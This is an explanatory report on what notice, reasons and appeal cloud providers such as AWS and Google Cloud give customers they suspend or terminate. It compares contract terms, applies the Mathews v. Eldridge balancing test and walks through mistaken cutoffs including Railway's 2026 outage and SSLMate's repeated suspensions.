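# Notice, explanation and appeal for customers cut off by compute and cloud providers

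## What does it mean for a cloud customer to be cut off, and what is due process?

A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents out computing, storage and networking over the internet. A business may keep nearly everything with one provider, including the servers behind its website, the databases that hold its orders and customer records, the backups of those databases, and the software its staff use every day. Many businesses also rent compute, meaning processing capacity and especially the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The provider controls the machines and the logins, so it can switch all of this off remotely, often within minutes and often in response to an automated signal.

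A cutoff is any loss of access that a provider imposes against the customer's wishes. Providers need this power because some people rent servers with stolen cards, send spam from them or use them to attack others. But providers can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how a mistaken automated suspension by Google Cloud took down the hosting company Railway, and the software of Railway's own customers, for about eight hours. What a provider owes such a customer is a question of due process, the legal term for the fair procedure a person can expect when a more powerful body takes something away.

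### What stops, and for whom

A suspended AWS customer cannot reach its stored data or running servers, and every request its programs send to AWS fails, according to an answer in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a thread on the company's help forum, AWS re:Post. AWS keeps the data for the time being and continues to charge for storage and use. The customer cannot reduce the bill by deleting resources, because AWS allows no deletion in a suspended account, even by its own support staff.

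Azure has left customers it cuts off with more access. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, as it stood in 2024, disabling a subscription stops its rented servers and most other services, but storage becomes read-only. The customer can still copy its data out and start rebuilding elsewhere, when without the data it could only wait.

The customer's own users also lose service, and they usually have no contract with the provider. Someone trying to book a clinic appointment sees an error page and doesn't know which company is behind it. The June 2026 AWS customer agreement makes the customer responsible for these "End Users". One user's misconduct can be grounds for suspending the customer, and AWS can also block an individual user directly. AWS provides no support to those users unless a separate agreement requires it, and it sends notice of a suspension to the customer, who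 has to tell the users.

How much a customer loses depends on what the provider suspends. AWS can block a single server or file store, and its *Abuse reporting FAQs* commits the company to trying the least invasive suspension. Google Cloud also describes broader suspensions. Suspending a project, Google's container for an application's servers, data and permissions, stops everything that runs inside it. Suspending a billing account stops every resource the account pays for, which may span many projects. Google can also act against an individual user. A suspended Cloud user loses access to Cloud projects but keeps Gmail, while someone whose entire Google account is disabled loses Drive, Photos and Cloud. If that person was a project's sole owner, the project stops too, so a violation of Google's rules unrelated to Cloud could in principle stop a company's servers. For this reason, Google advises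 customers to give every project more than one owner.

The widest block covers a whole organisation. Alexis-NG (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's help forum, told one locked-out user that such a block can follow an overdue bill or an expired domain name. Reinstalling apps or changing settings would not help, because only the organisation's chief administrator could raise the problem with Microsoft.

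### Suspension and termination

Suspension is a temporary loss of access that the provider can reverse. Termination ends the contract, and deletion of the customer's data usually follows. Under the AWS agreement, AWS may suspend a customer immediately on giving notice, but it must give 30 days' notice to terminate without a reason, and a customer in material breach ordinarily has 30 days to fix the breach. However, AWS may terminate at once if the problem behind a suspension cannot be fixed or remains after 30 days, if the loss of a technology supplier forces it to, or to comply with the law or a government request.

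The route also affects what happens to the data. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the customer's content for 30 days and lets a customer with no unpaid bills retrieve it. It does not promise this to customers it terminates for cause, which in this contract includes terminations due to the government requests.

Suspension can also turn into termination if it lasts long enough. A suspended AWS customer has 30 days to get the account reinstated before the company closes it, and 60 days after that the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the content. (A separate AWS guide, for organisations with many accounts, gives 90 days from the start of closure.) Google Cloud marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and completes the deletion about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner. On Azure, the period in 2024 ranged from one to 90 days, depending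 on the type of subscription. These deadlines limit how long an appeal can usefully take. Under AWS's 30- and 60-day periods, a customer who wins after four months may have nothing left to recover.

### Grounds for a cutoff, and who decides

The most obvious ground for cutting off a customer is unpaid bills, and another is suspected fraud. AWS's contract lets it suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could be fraudulent" or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, so AWS does not have to establish that either has happened.

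Hijacked accounts are harder to deal with, because the customer is a victim but the danger is still real. For example, a thief can find an access key that a developer left in public code and use the account to run servers that mine cryptocurrency. Google Cloud says that the mining it detects usually follows a compromise of this sort, and that intruders also take over customers' sites to host phishing pages, which trick visitors into handing over passwords. Contracts put most of this risk on the customer. AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

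A provider's terms also include an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, often including lawful ones. Google, for example, at one time barred many customers on its standard terms from mining cryptocurrency, according to CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?*, a 2021 guide by Lydia Leong, an analyst who once ran an internet provider's abuse department. Leong thought a legitimate business might break such rules by accident once or twice in many years, as when a salesperson sends spam or an intruder takes over a server.

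A legal order may leave the provider no choice, but the AWS contract also allows immediate termination on a "request" from a government body. Some customers lose service because of who they are or what business they are in. Leong gives the example of a provider whose policy excludes gambling. It may refuse any organisation connected to gambling, including offline gambling, and it is not obvious whether a state lottery counts. A provider that can end any contract on 30 days' notice does not strictly need a listed ground.

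Software makes many of the first decisions. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* says that Google's algorithms assess a project's past usage, the kinds of resources most legitimate customers use, and how known malicious projects behave. Google accepts that the algorithms can misclassify a customer's intended activity as abuse "in extremely rare instances", though the page gives no figure to support this estimate. A member of Google's staff reviews appeals.

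Human reviewers mostly work in departments with names like "fraud and abuse" or "trust and safety". At AWS, such a team reviews each outside report of abuse and works out which customer is responsible. The staff a customer normally deals with may not be involved. On the Google Cloud Community forum, for example, customers learn that ordinary support staff cannot see the status of an appeal. The provider's lawyers handle government demands, and executives probably decide whether to drop a prominent customer.

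Who decides also depends on what the customer signed. Most small customers click to accept standard terms. According to CloudPundit, providers vet these customers little and trust them little, so suspension can be immediate, largely automated and poorly explained. Large customers tend to negotiate a contract. Providers presume that their breaches are accidental, often exempt them from automated enforcement, and offer to help fix the problem. Leong based this account on her own experience and on years of talking to providers and their clients, since providers rarely publicise enforcement. If she is right, the customers most likely to face an automated cutoff also have the least bargaining power to contest it.

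### Due process and the balancing test

Due process for a cut-off customer has four parts. The first is notice that a cutoff is coming or has happened. The second is a statement of reasons, which gives the facts and the rule behind the decision in enough detail for the customer to answer. An innocent customer who is told only "you violated our terms" has nothing specific to rebut. The third is a chance to respond to someone who can change the decision. The fourth is a remedy if the decision was wrong, including at least restored service and data, and possibly money.

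US courts worked out much of the thinking behind this in disputes over government benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials could not stop a person's welfare payments without first holding something close to a trial. The recipient was entitled to receive detailed notice, question hostile witnesses, bring a lawyer, and have an impartial person decide on the evidence and explain the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court addressed how far these protections extend and set out what is still the standard test.

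Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one point in writing, the agency confirmed its view, and the payments stopped. Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and later for a full hearing. He sued instead, arguing that the hearing had to come before the money stopped. Two lower courts agreed with him. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two, after weighing three factors:

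- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Much of the Court's reasoning fits a formula, though the Court did not state one. A further safeguard is worth having when Δp × H > C, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a mistake, H is the harm from one mistake, and C is the cost of the safeguard in each case. The justices warned against considering only costs and benefits, since fairness was also at stake.

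The U.S. Supreme Court put Eldridge's interest below that of a welfare recipient, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and he would get back pay if he won, even though a final decision could take more than a year. On the risk of error, it thought that medical reports suited a written procedure. The two sides offered very different error rates. Of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, 58.6% were overturned, but the government counted only 3.3% of all decisions as wrong, leaving out mistakes already caught at the quicker reconsideration stage. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not controlling. The burden on the government included the cost of hearings and of paying benefits before the hearing to people who turned out not to qualify. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that because of the wait Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture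 to repossession, and his whole family was sleeping in one bed.

Applied to a cloud cutoff, the test gives reasons both for and against hearing the customer before suspension. The harm from a mistake can be severe and hard to undo. Back pay would have covered at least the payments Eldridge missed, but AWS's contract excludes liability for lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of its services, so a customer who gets its account back still bears the losses from the interruption. Hearing from the customer may also prevent many errors with little effort, since an algorithm may lack facts such as that a key was stolen or a security test was authorised. But waiting is more dangerous than it was in Eldridge's case. A benefit paid for a few months too long costs the treasury money, while a phishing page left up during an appeal keeps stealing strangers' passwords. This is a good case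 for suspending first and hearing the customer quickly afterwards, at least where the threat is ongoing. The case is much weaker when the ground is an unpaid bill or a customer's line of business, and it does not justify deleting data before anyone has reviewed the decision.

The constitutional duty, however, binds only the state, through the Fifth Amendment for the federal government and the Fourteenth for the states. A private company that suspends a customer on its own initiative violates neither amendment, no matter how abruptly it acts. But US courts have sometimes treated a private company as the state, for instance when it ran an entire town, and California's courts require basic notice and a hearing from certain powerful private bodies, such as hospitals and professional associations. A customer may also be able to challenge a government order to cut them off, because the order is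 an act of the state. Otherwise, a customer who wants notice, reasons or an appeal from a cloud provider has to rely on the contract, a statute, or a voluntary norm that the provider has agreed to follow.

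## What do providers promise a suspended customer?

Under their standard terms, AWS and Google Cloud promise customers very little before a suspension and not much more after it. AWS last updated its customer agreement on 1 June 2026, and Google Cloud's terms of service (2026) have the same date. ConductAtlas (2026), which uses software to track changes in companies' terms, recorded new versions of Google's terms in September and October.

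| | AWS, agreement of 1 June 2026 | Google Cloud, terms of 1 June 2026 unless dated otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | AWS may suspend "immediately upon notice to you" | For acceptable use violations, "Google will notify Customer and request that Customer correct the violation"; on other grounds Google may "immediately Suspend" |
| Reasons | No duty in the suspension clause | "At Customer's request", and "as soon as is reasonably possible", unless the law forbids it |
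| Cure period before suspension | None | "within 24 hours of Google's request", with wide exceptions |
| Appeal | None in the suspension or termination clauses | None in the suspension clause; a help page describes an appeal form |
| Deadline for an answer | None in those clauses | "within two business days" on a help page stored in October 2025; none on the page stored in September 2026 |
| Access to data meanwhile | AWS may block "any portion or all of the Services" | "users lose access to the suspended project resource" (guidelines stored in November 2026) |
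| Compensation | No service credits "for any period of suspension"; damages capped at 12 months' fees | No damages for lost revenue or profits; the rest capped at 12 months' fees (2025 version) |

Both companies promise far more notice of changes to their products than of account suspensions, which may come with no notice at all. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important feature, 90 days before it worsens a service guarantee and 30 days before it raises a price. Google promises 12 months before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement. These promises have exceptions, for example for legal duties and security risks.

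### "Immediately upon notice" at AWS

"Immediately upon notice" means AWS can email the customer and cut off service at the same time. It has to tell the customer, but it does not have to wait for a reply. The suspension clause sets no minimum content for the notice, so a single line announcing the suspension seems to be enough.

AWS must "reasonably determine" that it has grounds to suspend, which gives the customer some protection. A customer could argue in court that no reasonable company would have seen the customer's activity as a security risk. But a court would probably hear that argument long after the outage, and the contract excludes liability for most of the customer's losses.

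AWS ordinarily gives a customer 30 days to fix a material breach before it can terminate the agreement. But a material breach is also a ground for suspension, so AWS can switch off the customer's servers on the first day. A suspended online shop, for instance, would be unable to take orders while it fixed the breach.

AWS can also suspend a customer on a reasonable suspicion, whereas ordinary termination for breach requires an actual breach. An unresolved suspension can itself lead to termination, so a customer could lose its account even if AWS never establishes a breach. A wrongly suspected customer would presumably have to persuade AWS of its mistake, but the clause provides no procedure for this.

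Under its billing terms, AWS may choose not to charge for the period after a suspension "unless your account is reinstated". A reinstated customer can therefore be billed for the time it was suspended, while a customer that is never reinstated may owe nothing for that period.

### Google Cloud's 24-hour rule

Google Cloud's terms look more generous, because they give a customer 24 hours from Google's request to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy. The terms of 13 October 2025 included this rule (Google Cloud, 2025), and ConductAtlas found that the version of 12 October 2026 keeps it. A 2025 version of the terms also counts a notice as received when Google sends the email, so the 24 hours could pass before anyone at a small company sees an email sent on a Friday night.

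Google can also skip the 24 hours and suspend immediately if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its services or other customers, if it suspects that an intruder has access, or if it reasonably believes the law requires it. It can do the same if the customer has breached any of a list of restrictions elsewhere in the terms, one of which prohibits using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, the terms let Google suspend immediately for every violation that entitles a customer to 24 hours. A court might read the exception more narrowly, since otherwise the 24-hour rule would have almost no effect, but a customer can't count on that.

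In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google also extended the list of restrictions to cover AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A customer that uses an agent to mine cryptocurrency without Google's approval, for example, now appears to risk immediate suspension.

The 24 hours do not apply to unpaid bills. Google may suspend a customer after "any late payment", and the June terms set no grace period. If a customer disputes a bill in good faith before the due date, the disputed amount does not count as late. ConductAtlas recorded that the September revision also lets Google suspend a customer before any payment is late, if the customer pays by a delayed method such as a bank transfer and there is a risk of non-payment. The same revision lets Google terminate immediately for a material breach that it reasonably considers "incapable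 of being cured". Google previously had to give customers 30 days to cure a material breach, so the change brings its terms closer to those of AWS.

Google makes two promises that AWS's suspension clause lacks. It will tell a customer the basis for an immediate suspension if the customer asks, and it will lift the suspension once the circumstances behind it "have been resolved". Both are useful, but the first helps only customers who know they can ask, and the terms do not define how detailed the "basis" has to be. Google could perhaps meet the duty by replying "phishing", without identifying the page that triggered the suspension.

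### Data and money in the meantime

Neither company promises a suspended customer a chance to copy its data. AWS makes customers responsible for backing up their own content, which helps a suspended customer only if the backup is with another company. Azure's read-only storage was a milder arrangement, at least in 2024. Google also has a milder form of suspension for companies that resell its services. According to Google Cloud, when a reseller suspends a customer's billing account, the customer cannot create new servers but can still use and change existing ones. This would not stop a server that is attacking others, but it would be enough in many cases of unpaid bills.

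Compensation for a mistaken suspension is likely to be small. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, downtime and the value of a customer's content, and caps any other liability at the fees the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. Google's 2025 terms have a similar cap and exclude lost revenue, profits and goodwill. A company that spends $2,000 a month could therefore recover at most $24,000, and only for losses that the contract does not exclude. In both contracts, these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

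### Appealing a Google Cloud suspension

The process begins with an email to the project's owner. Google Cloud advises customers to check this address regularly, since a warning may leave them little time to act. It also recommends registering extra contacts for suspension notices and keeping its compliance emails out of spam. If a violation creates a security emergency, the customer may get no warning before the suspension. The email about the suspension itself may also fail to arrive. SSLMate, a company that sells website certificates, got none for its initial suspension and never learned the reason, according to its founder's blog, agwa.name.

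The customer then has to fix the problem and open the Appeals page in the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage their projects. The customer has to sign in as the project's owner and have permission to edit it. Being signed in to several Google accounts at once can cause an error. If the project belongs to a company's organisation on Google Cloud, an administrator can make another employee an owner, which may help if the original owner has left.

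The appeal must contain five things:

- what caused the issue;
- the steps the customer has taken to resolve it;
- whether the behaviour was intentional;
- the billing account ID;
- whether someone had compromised the project.

These questions suit a customer whose access key was stolen and who has since replaced it. They are harder to answer for a customer who did nothing wrong and had no intruder, because that customer has no cause or repair to describe. On an older help page, Google Cloud told customers in this position to explain the business reason for their activity. That is probably still the best answer, though it is not on the current list.

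A customer may also be unable to find out what happened. Google's instructions for hijacked projects tell customers to review activity in the console, open the logs (the records of what each program and user did) and delete any servers they did not create. But under Google's suspension guidelines, users lose access to a suspended project. If a thief uses a leaked key to mine cryptocurrency, the logs would normally show which key the thief used and when. Without them, the owner can replace every key it knows about but has to guess at the rest. Customers who keep a copy of their logs outside Google Cloud are much better able to write a convincing appeal.

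An incomplete appeal can also take longer. In a forum post of 7 May, *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, Google community manager ErikaB (2026) warned that incomplete appeals often need manual review or trigger automated requests for more information. This suggests that Google may handle some complete appeals without a person reading them closely, although its older help page promised that a team member would review each one.

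ErikaB also advised customers never to file a second appeal for the same case, because a duplicate can reset their place in the queue. This is a problem for anyone who finds new evidence after filing. Customers with access to the console can check progress through a link in the confirmation email, but should not reply to that email. Customers without access have to use a separate contact form and state which project is affected, why Google suspended it, when they appealed, and that they can't open the console. If Google never gave a reason for the suspension, they can't properly state one.

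In April 2026 a forum user, chrimerss (2026), replied to Google's email and received a message saying that this was not the correct way to respond. A reply on the forum had suggested asking billing staff through the support console, but the user could not access the console.

It is unclear how long customers wait for an answer. In a forum post, ErikaB acknowledged that they sometimes wait up to three weeks. The older help page, still available in October 2025, promised an answer "within two business days", and another version from Google Cloud, stored in December 2024, qualified this with "in most cases". Three weeks is about 15 business days, more than seven times the two-day target. This does not prove that appeals have become slower, because Google may often have missed that target in earlier years, and the post doesn't give the average wait or the share of appeals that take the full three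 weeks. The post also mentions an increase in posts about suspensions, often over suspected key misuse or hijacking, so many of the people waiting may be victims.

Google's current appeal instructions contain no time limit. In them, Google says only that it will review the appeal and reply with a "final disposition", and it mentions no second appeal or outside reviewer. The older two-day promise probably never gave customers a contractual right, because under Google's 2025 terms neither side can rely on statements outside the agreement, and the agreement does not mention the two days.

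Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months, and its guidelines make no exception for a pending appeal. Even a three-week wait is much shorter than that, so for most customers the more urgent danger is losing their own users while they wait.

### How size and support change the treatment

Lydia Leong, writing on CloudPundit in 2021, gives a more reassuring account of how providers behave in practice. She says a business customer is typically told clearly what the violation is, what the provider has done or will do by a certain date, and whom to contact. Providers want to keep customers who pay, and generally don't aim to punish them, but they do insist that the problem be fixed. Leong describes customers who wanted more than 30 days to deal with a hijacked server. Their providers refused because the server was a danger to others. If a customer repeatedly violates the rules,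 the provider may move from warnings and limited action to suspension or termination.

Leong's account is hard to reconcile with the experiences of SSLMate and the forum user. Part of the explanation may be that she was talking to different customers. She worked at Gartner, a research firm whose clients pay for advice on technology contracts and are probably larger customers than most people who post on help forums. She also accepts that automated enforcement can leave customers "entirely puzzled" about what they did. Her account is nearly six years old, and enforcement may have changed since.

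Leong thinks spending matters even among customers on the standard terms. Customers with an established history and large bills get somewhat more latitude, and providers may set a higher threshold for automated action against them. Providers may also be more patient with customers negotiating a larger contract. New customers are in the weakest position, because their innocent behaviour can resemble a pattern that the software treats as a sign of fraud.

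A negotiated contract can change the terms. Google's online terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline version. According to Leong, large customers can get more time to fix a breach or to pay, and more notice of changes to the service. They generally cannot negotiate the acceptable use policy, but they can get the provider to put in writing how it applies to them. For example, a security company that breaks into its clients' systems at their request could ask for a clause confirming that this work is allowed. Such a clause might prevent a suspension, which is better for the customer than a good appeal procedure.

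Providers may require a minimum level of spending or creditworthiness for these contracts, and do not always offer them to customers who qualify. Some start-ups don't know these contracts exist. Others take months to negotiate one and rely on the standard terms in the meantime, so a company can spend a lot with a provider and still have only a small customer's protections.

Paid support, which customers buy separately, does not necessarily give a suspended customer access to anyone who can lift the suspension. Google tells customers who cannot fix a violation themselves to contact Customer Care if they have a support package, and to consult the community forum if they don't. A support engineer may be able to help find a stolen key or a malicious file, but standard support teams cannot see the status of an appeal.

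In 2018, Google promised some customers a second human review before suspension and said it would offer round-the-clock chat support to customers who received account notices, 9to5Google reported. Leong notes that until about then, Google would terminate customers on standard terms without giving them any way to protest. The appeal form is therefore an improvement, although by 2026 Google's community manager was warning customers that an answer could take three weeks.

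## What happens to customers who are cut off by mistake?

Google Cloud's suspension of Railway on 19 May 2026 is the best documented mistake of this kind. Railway, which runs software for other developers, has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). The Stack (2026) reported that Railway says it spends about $2 million a month on Google Cloud. Railway also had an account manager at Google. If large customers are as safe from automated enforcement as Lydia Leong describes, Railway should have been among the safest.

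### Railway: minutes to restore the account, hours to restore the service

Khanduri and De Arkland, who work at Railway, published a timeline of the night:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and alerts its engineers |
| 22:19 | The engineers find that Google Cloud has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files a top-priority ticket and contacts its account manager |
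| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the servers stay off and the disks stay unreachable |
| 22:35 | Software that Railway runs outside Google Cloud starts to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All the disks are back |
| 01:38 | The network carries traffic again |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard, logins and programming interface all work |
| 06:14 | Railway ends the recovery and starts monitoring |

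The reported suspension time of 22:20 can't be exactly right, because Railway's alarms had gone off ten minutes earlier. Google therefore kept Railway out of its account for between nine and about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

Part of the gap comes from how a suspension works. Google had stopped Railway's servers and cut off their disks and network. Lifting the suspension restored Railway's permission to use them but did not switch them back on, and each had to be recovered separately. The disks took 85 minutes. Railway then had its data but could not serve it until Google's networking returned, more than an hour and a half later. When Khanduri and De Arkland wrote their report, they were still waiting for Google to confirm whether this delay was on its side.

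Railway then had to restart its systems in stages. It delayed customers' software updates so that the backlog would not overwhelm its machines. Its systems also retried so many failed requests to GitHub, a site where developers store code, that GitHub began to limit them, which temporarily stopped some users from logging in.

The suspension also made software that did not run on Google Cloud unreachable. Railway rents servers from AWS and has its own machines. Its proxies, which receive visitors' requests, need a directory to find each customer's software, and the service that supplies the directory ran only on Google Cloud. The proxies kept a copy, but it began to expire at 22:35. After that, software on the other machines was still running, but visitors could not reach it. Railway took responsibility for this design and said it would remove the dependency and keep Google Cloud only as a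 backup.

Railway's users could do little except wait. They could not even retrieve their database backups, which were accessible only through Railway's dashboard or API, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. One business customer moved to Azure as an emergency measure.

Railway got its suspension reversed about as quickly as a customer could hope for, but its service was still disrupted for most of a night. A quick review after suspension therefore helps a customer with a complicated system less than it might seem, which makes a warning beforehand more valuable.

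### Did Google warn Railway?

Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google suspended many accounts in one automated action, with "no proactive outreach to individual customers" beforehand. TechRadar, which did not name its source, reported instead that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users that they might be locked out.

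Both accounts could be true. Google might have warned the accounts where it saw mining and then suspended a wider group that included Railway. It might also have sent Railway a warning that nobody read. But Angelo Saraceno, an engineer at Railway, said the company's contacts at Google "were confused" (Sharwood, 2026, *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*). This would be odd if Google had a record of warning Railway. Railway has an interest in blaming Google, but its account is better supported because named employees have vouched for it.

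Saraceno theorized that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. This is plausible because Railway runs other people's code, and a few users mining cryptocurrency could make its whole account look suspicious. But nobody has published evidence that this happened, and Railway maintains that the suspension was incorrect.

Saraceno also said that Google's support team took an hour to engage. Railway had its account back well before then, which suggests that the account manager got the suspension lifted and that the support team helped only with the recovery, if at all. A customer with no account manager would have had to wait for the support team.

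Google still does not seem to have explained the suspension publicly. It was more open in 2024, after it deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google said its operators had left a setting blank, which caused the fund's systems to be deleted automatically after a fixed term, as The Stack recalled. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, issued a joint statement with UniSuper in which Google took all the blame, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. UniSuper recovered only because it had a backup with another provider.

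The UniSuper deletion had nothing to do with suspected abuse, so Google could explain it without revealing how it detects abusers. Google may have said less about Railway because a fuller explanation could reveal those methods. But it could still say which ground it relied on and whether it sent a warning, since neither would do much to help someone mining cryptocurrency avoid detection.

### SSLMate: three suspensions and no explanation

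SSLMate, the certificate company, had a much smaller presence on Google Cloud. It used the service mainly to connect to its customers' own Google Cloud accounts, with their permission, and publish the records needed for their certificates. It created a separate machine login for each customer, a method based on a suggestion in Google's documentation. Google suspended SSLMate's account three times, as its founder, Ayer, recounts in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025).

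The first suspension came in 2024. Ayer did not learn of it right away because the errors appeared only on his customers' screens. Google told him to email support from the address linked to the account, but the message bounced because Google had disabled that address. When he wrote from another address, support staff at first refused to discuss the case because he wasn't writing from the linked one. They then asked for his project ID numbers, which he could look up only in the console he was locked out of.

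After several emails and a phone check, Ayer got back into the console, but two projects were still suspended. A day later Google locked him out again. Twelve hours after that, he received automated emails saying that Google had reinstated his projects, but he still could not open the console. It took another seven hours for everything to work. Google never told him what had gone wrong, so he could not prevent it from happening again.

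Google suspended Ayer's projects again on 24 October 2025. This time he had an automatic check in place and noticed quickly. He logged in without trouble, and Google then emailed him that it had reinstated the projects on the basis of information he had provided. He mentions no appeal or other message to Google, and Google had never told him that the projects were suspended.

A week later Google suspended most of the projects for a third time. The console now showed an appeal form and a notice of an unspecified terms of service violation. Ayer filed an appeal that Friday. On Sunday he received an automated email saying that Google had suspended SSLMate's access completely. On Monday his blog post about the suspensions reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Google reinstated most of the projects shortly afterwards and the rest within hours, again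 without giving a reason.

Google gave no explanation, so Ayer couldn't tell whether it restored the project on Monday because of the publicity or because it had granted his appeal in the ordinary way. The timing is consistent with both, since Monday was only one business day after he filed the appeal and Google Cloud was then aiming to answer appeals within two. He also couldn't tell why one customer's connection kept working through all three suspensions, although its login belonged to the same suspended project as the others.

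The suspensions also created a security risk. Ayer decided he could no longer rely on a Google account for this work, which left him with two alternatives. He could have each customer create a permanent key for SSLMate, which is easy to set up but dangerous if it leaks, or he could use a secure method that turned a one-step set-up for each customer into seven steps. He leaned towards the secure method, but a company with less patient customers might well choose permanent keys. Attackers often use stolen keys to hijack accounts, which is the kind of abuse Google's detection systems look for.

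### What Google changed in 2018

Google had promised to fix much of this years earlier. On 28 June 2018 it cut off a company that used Google Cloud to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. The company received emails about "potential suspicious activity" only after its systems were off. *Relying on Google Cloud* (2018) quotes the customer's account, in which the support chat was closed and there was no phone number to call. Google asked for a photo of the credit card and the identity document of the cardholder, who was the company's chief financial officer.

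The emails also gave the company three days before Google deleted everything. Google later said that the three-day deadline was an error and that its policy allowed 30 days, according to Tech Monitor.

The customer's complaint spread widely, and Google responded on 18 July with Google Cloud's *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). The changes depended on how a customer paid and how established it was, as described in The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018):

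- Established customers who paid offline, typically by invoice, would no longer face automatic suspension for suspected fraud.
- Established customers who paid online would get a warning and five days to fix the problem.
- Everyone else would get a second human review before a suspension.

Google also said it would retrain its staff and change who had the authority to suspend an account. 9to5Google reported that the company would also re-examine the signals it used to detect fraud.

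These promises were substantial and would probably have saved the wind and solar company, at least if Google had counted it as established. But they did not help Henry Harrison, who was paying to run a long series of computations as a hobby. In *Project repeatedly suspended*, Harrison (2019) reports that Google had suspended him four times by early January 2019, apparently because his project looked like cryptocurrency mining. Each time he appealed and got his account back after two days, and about a week later Google suspended him again. Billing staff couldn't tell him why, though they assured him it would not happen again.

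Paul Nash, a product manager at Google, replied in the same forum thread that people do review suspensions but make mistakes, and that the checks meant to catch those mistakes sometimes fail. The reviewers who granted Harrison's appeals may have left the detection system unchanged, so that it kept flagging the same harmless pattern. Google could have spared him the later suspensions by recording that his workload was legitimate. Harrison could perhaps have changed the workload if anyone had told him what looked wrong.

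Railway's case is a harder test of the 2018 promises. Nash thought that a business spending $10,000 a month was fairly likely to pay by invoice, so Railway, which spends about 200 times as much, probably does too. If so, it was in the best protected group when an automated action took it offline. Google may not have broken its promise, since the promise covered suspected fraud and Google has not said what it suspected in Railway's case. Google's later terms also prevent customers from relying on statements outside the contract, such as the blog post that contained the promise.

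Cases like these cannot show how many suspensions the changes prevented, because a customer whom Google warned in time has no outage to complain about.

### AWS and Seuros: a disputed mistake

Abdelkader Boudih, an open-source developer who writes as Seuros, had been an AWS customer for ten years. His *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (2025) describes what happened over 20 days in July 2025. Unlike in the Google cases, AWS did send a warning and give a reason.

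On 10 July AWS asked a customer to verify his account within five days, two of which fell on a weekend. When he asked support on 14 July what AWS needed, the verification form had already expired. He received a new form on 20 July and sent an identity document and a utility bill the next day. AWS replied that it could not read the document, and on 23 July it closed the account.

Boudih then asked whether his data still existed. For several days, support staff gave him general assurances and refused him temporary access to copy the data. At the end of July they told him that AWS had terminated his resources because he had not completed the verification in time. AWS normally keeps a closed account's data for weeks, so this would have departed from its own rules.

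It turned out to be largely wrong. Boudih published his story on 2 August. Two days later Tarus Balog, an AWS employee, emailed to say that his managers had seen the post and asked him to investigate. Balog took the case to vice-president level, and AWS restored the account on 6 August. Boudih reports in *AWS Restored My Account* (2025) that his servers had only been stopped, and that a database was gone but AWS had kept a copy dated 19 July. He still lost some recent work.

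Balog also explained that another AWS customer had been paying Boudih's bills, which linked the two accounts, and that when that customer stopped paying, Boudih's resources were affected too. Boudih says that he had a working card on file and that AWS refused to switch the billing to it.

AWS disputes that it made a mistake. It told Windows Central (*AWS Data Crisis*, 2025) that it had given advance warning and followed its standard procedures for failed verification, and that the suspension was not caused by a system error or accident. AWS has a point about the decision to suspend, since the person paying the bills had disappeared and AWS had reason to ask who the customer was. But its staff gave a customer false information about whether his data existed, and Balog told Boudih that AWS had opened a formal internal review to prevent a repeat.

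Boudih also repeated a theory, from an anonymous person claiming to work at AWS, that a mistyped test command had deleted a batch of low-activity accounts. Boudih said he could not prove it. His servers turned out to be intact, which makes the theory less likely, though he took the restoration as some support for it.

The warning helped Boudih little because the rest of the process failed. By his account, Gmail had filed the first email under promotions, and he saw it only by chance. Nine support agents later answered him from a no-reply address, and none could change the decision. Meanwhile, water damaged the server room of a call centre with 60 employees, which asked him to restore its systems from his backups. He couldn't, because the encryption keys were on one of the servers that AWS had stopped.

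### The Google account ban of November 2026

*Google mistook a developer for a bot* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that Google disabled an account belonging to Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer at Railway, on 28 November 2026. It was a general Google account, and anyone who loses one also loses access to Google Cloud.

Unlike SSLMate, Dunnagan got a reason from Google. The notice said that someone appeared to have used his account together with several others to violate Google's policies, and that a bot might have created the account. Google would consider deleting it from 24 October 2027 unless he resolved the problem (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*).

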